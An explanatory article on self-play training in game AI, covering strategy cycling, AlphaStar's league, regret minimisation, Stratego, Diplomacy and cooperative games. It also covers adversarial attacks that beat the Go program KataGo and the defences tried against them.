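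The first learner's moves also average one third each, but this matches the equilibrium only because the game is symmetrical. If a win with rock scores 2 instead of 1, the equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The first learner still follows the same cycle and averages one third each, and an opponent who always plays rock gains 1/3 a round against that average. Fictitious play approaches the equilibrium in this game too.

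### The spinning top

AlphaGo Zero trained only against its best version so far, and its developers saw no such cycling. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It proposes that in games people find interesting, the strategies form the shape of a spinning top, where height is a strategy's overall strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. A few strategies at the bottom lose to everything. In the middle, many styles of play beat one another in circles. The shape narrows near the top because the outcome there depends mostly on skill and less on style.

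The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player identifies their strategy by a number of about 1,000 bits, encoded in the order in which they fill 180 points on their own half of the board. Both players then look up the two numbers in a fixed table that determines who must lose, and that player resigns. Since any table will do, one can be chosen in which the strategies form a single cycle. These strategies are unrealistic, but the construction shows how much room a learner has to move without getting stronger.

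The remedy is to train against a population. If a new strategy has to beat a group that covers every style at one level, it must come from a higher level. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on nine games, with roughly 1,000 players per game. Most were tree-search programs of varying strength, and some were set up to lose. The researchers started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a certain size, which differed between games, the process reached the strongest players in almost every case.

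The remedy failed in some games. In the Disc game, which theorists designed to be cyclic, no population size was enough. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, players must mix more styles as their skill grows.

The evidence for the shape in full-sized games is indirect, since the players were samples and the Go experiment used a 3×3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in real human games, with strong cycling among players rated 1300 to 1700, and suggests that this is one reason people get stuck there. Czarnecki and colleagues also note that tree search lets a program start higher on the spinning top, where it needs less variety in its opponents. This explanation fits AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress, although they proposed it after the fact. Some cycles remain even near the tip, and specially trained opponents have beaten superhuman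 Go programs.

### AlphaStar's league

The video game StarCraft II is a harder case. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. A program has about 10^26 possible choices at each step, and army types beat one another in a cycle, much as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind's program AlphaStar dealt with these difficulties.

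One comparison of ways to choose opponents used a simplified setting with one map and one matchup. A program that trained only against its latest self reached a rating of 1,519, but it won only 46% of games on average against the past version it did worst against. Fictitious self-play, which chooses among all past versions with equal probability, raised that figure to about 70% but lowered the rating to 1,143. Many of its games were against old versions that it already beat nearly every time.

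AlphaStar therefore favours opponents that still often beat the learner. If the learner beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight is (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number. With p = 2, an opponent that wins half its games gets 25 times the weight of one that wins a tenth. Mixing this scheme with ordinary self-play gave a rating of 1,540 while keeping the worst win rate at about 70%.

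The full system goes further and trains a league of programs with different purposes:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against the latest main agents, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against past exploiters and older players that they can no longer beat.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. It doesn't matter if they lose to everyone else.
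- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league.

DeepMind's post announcing the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat every opponent. In the simplified tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

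The full league had 12 learning programs, including one main agent for each of the game's three races. Each program trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, and the league accumulated almost 900 distinct players. DeepMind entered the main agents anonymously on the game's official server, with a limit on how fast they could act. They reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, which placed all three in Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

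Before self-play, AlphaStar learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, which alone put it above 84% of players. During self-play it was penalized for straying from the imitation policy, and it sometimes received extra reward for following an opening from a human game. When Vinyals and colleagues removed the human data in their simplified tests, the rating fell to 149, below both imitation alone (936) and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent (418).

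A program that can use only ground units has to carry out a long series of steps before air units become useful, and random exploration is very unlikely to find that series. The league preserves known strategies, but self-play could not discover enough new ones in these tests.

### Hidden cards

In Go, both players see the whole board, and a good move is one that leads to a good position. In a card game with hidden information, a move's value also depends on what the player would have done with other cards.

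A small betting game shows why. Two players put one chip each into a pot. The first draws a winning or a losing card with equal probability, and can then bet two more chips. The second player can't see the card and must either match the bet or give up the pot. If the first player only ever bets with a winning card, the second learns to give up whenever there is a bet. If the first also bets with every losing card, half the bets are bluffs. Compared with giving up, matching a bet gains four chips against a bluff and loses two otherwise, so the second player should then match every time. The two choices are equally good when one bet in three is a bluff, which happens when the first player bluffs with half the losing cards.

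The right way to play a losing card depends on how the player treats a winning card, even though nobody holds both at once. Strategies can also cycle in this game. More bluffing leads opponents to match more often, which discourages bluffing. Opponents then give up more often, which makes bluffing profitable again. Tree search like AlphaZero's is unsound here because it treats a position's value as independent of the players' strategies elsewhere in the game.

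Poker programs handle this with regret minimisation. The regret for a move is how much better the player would have done by always choosing it instead of following the policies actually used. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, give the rule in its simplest form. After each round,

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v̄

where v(a) is what move a would have earned against the opponent's actual move, and v̄ is the expected payoff of the learner's current mix of moves. In the next round, the learner chooses each move with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative regrets. If no regret is positive, it chooses evenly.

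Suppose a learner starts by playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the opponent plays paper. The learner's expected payoff is 0, so the regrets are −1 for rock, 0 for paper and 1 for scissors, and the learner switches to scissors. If the opponent then plays rock, scissors earns −1. Rock would have earned 1 more and paper 2 more, so the total regrets become 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors. The learner next plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game learn this way, their average policies converge to an equilibrium.

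Counterfactual regret minimisation extends this to long games by keeping regrets for every combination of what a player can see and what has happened so far. With methods of this family and no human games, researchers essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015, and the program Libratus beat top professionals at the no-limit version in 2017.

### Stratego

The strongest poker methods track what each player might be holding. This is practical in Texas hold'em, where a player has one of 1,326 possible hands. There are far more possibilities in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at more than 10^33.

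DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used a different remedy for cycling. It learns by self-play with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which makes the latest policy settle instead of circling the equilibrium. The program then makes the settled policy the new reference and repeats the process. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in 2022. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue that its opponents there were far from the best and that they did not know they were facing a program whose strategy never changed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

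The rival program, Ataraxos, also learns from scratch and damps its learning with a penalty that pulls it toward random moves. The penalty and the size of the policy changes both start large and shrink together during training. When the developers weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but lost variety in its play, which often made it easy to exploit. Weakening it too slowly left the program underdeveloped.

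Before each move in a match, Ataraxos searches by guessing the opponent's hidden pieces many times, playing out possible continuations for each guess, and making one more damped adjustment to its policy. Removing the part of the damping that keeps this adjustment close to the trained policy lowered its rating from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had without search. The search had adjusted the policy to beat the program's own way of playing, which other opponents do not share.

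In 2025 Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt, and received extra money for each win or draw. The match was therefore a better test of safety than anonymous online games, although it did not measure exploitability directly. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

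Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, whereas Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator, but Ataraxos also needed far fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion.

Self-play can work in games with hidden information without such careful damping. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain self-play, with a reward based only on winning or losing, to train a program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. A version of the network whose weights were averaged over recent training was consistently stronger than the latest version. This averaging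 loosely resembles fictitious play, which averages strategies rather than weights.

Beating the best people is a weaker achievement than reaching an equilibrium. In their 2021 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, in which both sides move at once. In 26 games against top players it scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. The researchers then froze DORA and trained an opponent to beat it, which won 90.5% of games. Letting DORA search for additional moves during play reduced this only to 85.8%. The guarantee of safety applies to an exact equilibrium, and in large games programs only approximate one.

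### More than two players

With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a player the equilibrium's expected score. One opponent can change strategy without gaining anything and still shift points from that player to another, and several opponents can change strategy together.

Choosing among equilibria is also a problem. Suppose two people walking toward each other on a narrow path each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, so two programs trained separately may each score 1 with a copy of themselves and 0 with each other. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a strategy from one equilibrium does just as well against a strategy from another.

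The full version of Diplomacy has both problems. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. One player's gain is a loss to the others as a group, but players must cooperate for a time to make progress. A unit can support another player's attack only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's plans from their moves.

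Bakhtin and colleagues trained a seven-player DORA from scratch. They tested it by placing one copy of a program among six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The last program in the table started from human games, then improved its judgement of positions by self-play, but still took its candidate moves from the original imitation policy.

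| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run was alone |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA is very strong in games with copies of itself and a little below average in games with programs that play like people. It does badly even with copies of an agent trained the same way in a separate run, which is good evidence that different runs of self-play settle on incompatible ways of playing.

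The 2022 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues describes a successor, Diplodocus, that stays close to human play throughout self-play. Each simulated player maximises

expected score − λ × (distance from a policy that imitates people)

A large λ makes the player behave much like a person, while a small one makes it mostly pursue points. Diplodocus trains with a mixture of both but uses a small λ for its own moves in real games, so it learns to play well among people without copying all their mistakes. A version that started from human games and then trained by unconstrained self-play drifted away from human play and scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, while two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

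In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, with an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, too much to show that they were better than the best people. DORA, which had used no human data, averaged 13% and came 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games, so the human data evidently helped Diplodocus.

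Self-play can succeed even without a guarantee. It has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players compete much more than they cooperate. Conventions matter most when players depend on each other. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, because a program that learned from scratch in a game with free communication would almost certainly not end up using English.

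### Partners who share a goal

Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together. The team builds five coloured stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only limited hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which programs trained by self-play may come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", whatever its colour. Only a partner from the same training run would understand this convention.

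*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reproduced the problem in a tiny version of the game. In 30 training runs from different random starting points, the programs settled on different conventions and failed when paired with programs that had learned other conventions.

Researchers have tried to remove such arbitrary choices without using human data. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses the fact that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable. During training, the two partners see the colours under different, randomly shuffled names, so a private meaning for "blue" stops working. Programs can still form secret conventions that survive the shuffling, such as letting a hint about any colour stand for a particular move. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains a player to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them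 at random. A hint then conveys only the facts it states, so the players have no secret convention to learn.

The table gives that paper's average scores for the three-player game.

| Method | With copies of itself | With separately trained copies | With a bot that plays like people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning (first level) | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

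Off-belief learning scores more than three points lower with copies of itself, but it almost eliminates the gap between that score and its score with programs trained separately by the same method. With the human-like bot, it gains less than one point. Human players have their own conventions, and a program that has learned to avoid conventions hasn't learned theirs. A program's score with copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how well it plays with people. Ataraxos, which also plays Hanabi, averages 24.65 points in the two-player game, but that is with a copy of itself.

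More recent work brings back the human conventions. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides test partners trained on more than 100,000 human games, along with about 3,000 games that other researchers can learn from. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) has language models write programs that play Hanabi. In one version of the task, the models receive a set of conventions used by human players and are told to aim for the best score with independently written partners. They are also told that the program with the highest self-play score may not be the best choice.

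In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen, both players can see everything, but they still have to anticipate each other's movements. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that self-play programs did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than programs trained to work with that model. Experiments with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

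*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes how a program trained by self-play can fail in even the simplest kitchen. If a person leaves plates on several counters, the program may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down an onion. It can perform every step needed to make the soup, but it rarely encountered a kitchen in that state during self-play.

One response is to train with more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) generates partners with deliberately different conventions and trains a program, CoMeDi, to work with all of them. In a study with 25 people, CoMeDi was the only program to score above 3.25, the average people achieved with an expert human partner. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

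*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. Methods trained in a single kitchen, including CoMeDi, failed when tested in 100 new ones, but the program trained with both kinds of variety still worked. In a study with 73 people, it also coordinated better than earlier methods on two of the standard kitchens.

Variety among training partners helps only if it includes what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Partners trained to maximise the score make only onion soup, however varied their routes around the kitchen. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes, and a program trained with those partners then disrupts the person's tomato soup. The paper proposes adding partners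 with preferences that the game's score does not reward.

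## Why superhuman Go programs can still be beaten

In 2022, researchers built a program that plays Go worse than an amateur but beat KataGo, a superhuman program trained by ordinary self-play, almost every time. KataGo lost even though self-play ought to be safer in Go than in Overcooked, where self-play programs play badly with unfamiliar partners. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play can in principle reach an equilibrium.

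### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating measures a program's average strength against the opponents it plays. Exploitability measures its worst-case strength, which is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. A program that always beats 999 of 1,000 opponents and always loses to the other one has an average score of 99.9% and a worst-case score of zero.

KataGo is very strong on average. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. But Shin began with a head start of two stones, and in the deciding game he had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. He won that game through a calm contest over territory, without using a trick.

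Ratings based on games among a group of players won't reveal a weakness that all of them share and none can exploit. KataGo's website rates its networks this way, and warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated as a result.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In self-play both sides learn, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues stopped KataGo's strongest network of the time from learning and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

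When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that work against KataGo even if a sensible player would refute them at once. To do this, the researchers needed to run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but they did not need to see its weights.

An untrained adversary plays at random and would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more. By the end of training, KataGo was using 131,072 visits a move, where a visit is one simulation the program runs before choosing its move.

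The first weakness found was close to a technicality. An adversary trained with the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It won by leading KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was then ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that restricted when KataGo could pass, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a flaw that no simple rule could fix.

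### The ring

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is usually safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

The adversary makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join up into a large ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. The adversary then fills the empty points beside the ring one by one until it captures the whole ring, which decides the game. KataGo could have rescued the ring earlier, but its network rates the ring as safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

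This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model allows for some cycles like this near the tip, but this one is large enough to matter in practice.

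People can also carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack against several other leading Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, while an amateur would expect to win no games against either program.

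People had used and studied KataGo for more than three years before this, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw.

### Three attempts to fix it

The ring is easy to explain to a beginner, so it seems a superhuman program could learn to handle it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The table gives their main results and, for comparison, those of Wang and colleagues. Except in the 2022 rows, where there was no defence against rings, the researchers either trained the attacker against the defence or retrained an older attacker to beat it.

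| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
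| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring and gift positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Go program with a transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

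KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the simplest defence in December 2022. He had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%, but it rose back to 92% after Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary against the defended program, using 8% as much compute as the defence had taken. Their introduction doesn't give the search setting for the 92% figure, so the rows for 4,096 and 65,536 visits are a better guide to how well the attack works against deep search.

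They also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, expecting to capture one back. Go forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so KataGo can't recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider that network superhuman. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Another round of retraining produced an adversary that built larger, more oblong rings and beat the updated network.

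For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and training the attacker. The defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved defender, and so on for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary for a general audience, compares the process to the arms race in computer security. At 16 visits or more, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but it remained vulnerable to the next one.

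To test the final defender more fairly, the team trained a new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions. With under 5% of the defender's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which this attacker led KataGo to build several "bamboo joints", two pairs of stones with a gap between them, which are normally an efficient way to connect. By move 102, these joints had become part of a large ring.

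The last defence was to change the network. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable all used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. It beat Go professionals in two games out of three, and they estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. Even with twice as much search, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attacker. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

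### Why KataGo misjudges rings

More search helps, but the attack still won 72% of games against a program using 10 million visits, so too little search can't be the whole explanation. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search has to follow the attack nearly to the capture before it finds a position that contradicts that rating. The gift attack fits this account. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu describes it as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why search fixes it more easily.

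The type of network was a plausible cause. A comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to Wu, suggests that the network learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. The network passes a count of nearby empty points from each part of the group to the neighbouring parts. On a group that branches like a tree, these counts can add up correctly, but on a ring they could travel all the way round and include the same points again. The comment estimates that a shortcut of this kind would work in more than 99.9% of cases, which leaves the network little pressure to learn anything better. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks together with scarce data were the main reason.

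The transformer's losses are strong evidence that convolution is not the only cause, though Tseng and colleagues note that a much deeper transformer or some other design might do better. Wang and colleagues compared the convolutional network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. A few components in one layer responded very differently, and training on ring positions changed the same components. So the network can represent at least some of the difference, but it does not learn a rule that covers rings in general.

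The remaining possible cause is the training games. Wu reports that rings are rare in self-play, and a network that rates them as safe would keep them rare, because neither player would have a reason to attack a ring or avoid building one. Few games would then be decided by the capture of a ring, so the network would rarely get the results that could correct its rating.

The response to Wu's first defence supports this explanation. Within two months, starting a few tenths of a percent of games with a ring on the board had dramatically changed the network's evaluation of many such positions. But if scarcity were the only cause, nine rounds in which almost a fifth of the games were against a ring attacker should have done more. Wu answers that there are an enormous number of different rings. They vary in size, in whether they enclose a safe space, in whether the group inside can survive, and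 in whether the ring is racing to capture stones outside it. Each attacker finds one or two variants and explores no further. To a human player, the variants in Tseng and colleagues' experiments differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

The best-supported cause is therefore a lack of variety, combined with a network that generalises poorly from the variants it has seen. Researchers could test this directly by training a strong Go program against a varied population, including opponents like AlphaStar's exploiters, and then attacking it. Both teams propose this, along with the method behind DeepNash, but neither tried it.

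### Whether the defences are working

These results also give some reason to think KataGo can be made harder to exploit. The original attack worked at almost any level of search, while later ones were usually less reliable. Retraining the attacker against the May 2023 network took another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute of its original training, and yielded a win rate of 47% at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical. The newly trained attacker's results also support this view, since its win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving at the higher setting.

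The defender has to find attacks before it can train against them. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A defence that stops one attacker at 4,096 visits may also not stop another, since the ninth-round attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits with 26% of the defender's computation. A person who learns an attack from published games needs none of this computation, and human experts carried out several of the newer attacks by hand against the defended programs.

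The most recent published tests of the ring attack on KataGo appear to have used its May 2024 network. The project has since released stronger networks, including the 2026 transformers, and AI Sensei reports that these misread complicated fights less often. This improvement in average strength may also have made them less vulnerable to the ring attack, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained is a reason not to assume so. Ratings from games between KataGo networks cannot show whether the vulnerability has decreased.

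### Beyond Go

The evidence from KataGo covers one program in one game, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go lets an attacker build very large structures whose fate depends on the whole board, and small changes to them produce an almost endless number of unfamiliar cases. The attackers could also play a frozen program as often as they liked and run its network on any position, which many real opponents cannot do. A program that kept learning during the contest might fix a weakness before anyone could fully exploit it.

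In other respects, Go should be an easy game in which to achieve robustness. The players have few options at each turn, the rules define success exactly, and the best programs are far above human level. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is hard to achieve here, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings. The evidence from other games is more limited but consistent with this. DORA, the Diplomacy program, also lost heavily to an opponent trained to beat it. Earlier work had found similar weaknesses in simulated humanoid fighters trained by self-play, although those were well below human skill. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It searches for situations that a policy handles badly, without training an opponent, and works with any type of agent.

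These experiments don't show that learning from human examples would have been safer, because neither team trained a Go program of comparable strength on human games and attacked it in the same way. Human players seldom build large rings either, so a program that learned only from their games might have the same gap. Image classifiers and language models, which learn largely from human data, also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them.

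## What the systems were given and what they found for themselves

Samuel's checkers program learned by playing itself, but Samuel chose the features it could take into account and set the value of a piece by hand. Modern systems that learn without human examples also depend on people, though to very different degrees. People can supply any of the following:

- the rules, including which actions are legal
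- a simulator, which works out the result of each action and lets the program practise millions of times
- the success condition, such as winning a game or matching a known answer
- intermediate rewards for events that people believe lead to success
- the network's design, including the form in which it receives information
- settings that people tune, such as the speed of learning or the length of a search
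- recorded games
- a pretrained model, which is a network that has already learned to predict text, most of it written by people

Only recorded games and pretrained models contain human examples. Intermediate rewards can come close to being examples, because the program receives them for events that good players try to bring about. The table compares five systems.

| Human input | AlphaGo Zero | MuZero | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
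|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Full rules, for playing and looking ahead | Legal moves in the current position only | Enforced by the game | Enforced by the game | None beyond a required layout |
| Simulator | Yes | For playing, not for looking ahead | The game itself | The game itself | None, but a program checks answers |
| Success condition | Winning | Winning, or the score in Atari games | Winning | Winning | A correct answer, or code that passes tests |
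| Intermediate rewards | None | None in board games | Some, for following human openings | Many, set by hand | One, for layout |
| Network design | Matched to the Go board | Separate parts to represent, predict and evaluate positions | Hand-designed for the game | Hand-designed for the game | An existing language model |
| Tuned settings | Search settings, from trial runs | Search length and others | Mix of opponents and others | Many, changed during training | Learning speed, length limit and others |
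| Recorded games | None | None | 971,000 | Only statistics on items people buy | None |
| Model pretrained on human text | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go they gave AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method that works even if a game stops before the borders are settled, the shape of the board, and the game's symmetries. They did not give it the ban on filling in one's own safe spaces, which all earlier programs had used. But the list does not cover what people contributed to the learning process. DeepMind borrowed the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search settings automatically, by testing how well they worked with a network from a preliminary run. The final training run went ahead without human intervention because the trial runs had already shown which settings worked.

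### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero, who gathers gold and experience, buys items and fights. Players see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play a version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The program makes around 20,000 decisions in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes.

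Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. In training, the network played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Training took 180 days over ten months. In that time, OpenAI made more than twenty major changes to the program and the game, each time keeping what the network had learned instead of starting again.

A single result at the end of the game says little about which of 20,000 decisions mattered, so OpenAI also rewarded or penalised many events along the way. The team wrote the list at the start from its own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. These are some of the entries:

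| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Spending a second in the wrong lane of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

The entry for killing an enemy is −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn separate rewards. The negative entry lowers the total to what the team thought reasonable.

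OpenAI then adjusted these numbers in several ways. It subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward, which made the rewards zero-sum. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes grow much more powerful during a game, and without this correction the program would have learned mostly from the late stages. After 40 minutes, destroying a barracks is worth 6 × 0.6⁴ = 0.78, while winning is still worth 5. Finally, a setting called team spirit, τ, mixed each hero's own reward with the team's:

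reward = (1 − τ) × hero's own reward + τ × team's average reward

OpenAI raised τ, the weight of the team's average reward in each hero's reward, from 0.3 to 1 during training. A low value helps early on because each hero's reward depends more on its own actions, making it easier to learn what worked. At 1, all the heroes receive the same reward, so each is trained to help the team.

People also wrote scripts that decided which items to buy, in what order to improve a hero's abilities, and how to control the unit that delivers items. In training, the program varied the items at random, using statistics on what people buy for each hero. Berner and colleagues say these statistics were the only data from human games that they used. OpenAI Five therefore had no human examples of how to move or fight, though people guided it in many other ways.

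In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the game's annual championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether unusual strategies could beat it consistently. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that people abandoned. Excluding those, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. Four days is a short test, given that KataGo was in use for more than three years before anyone exploited its weakness with rings.

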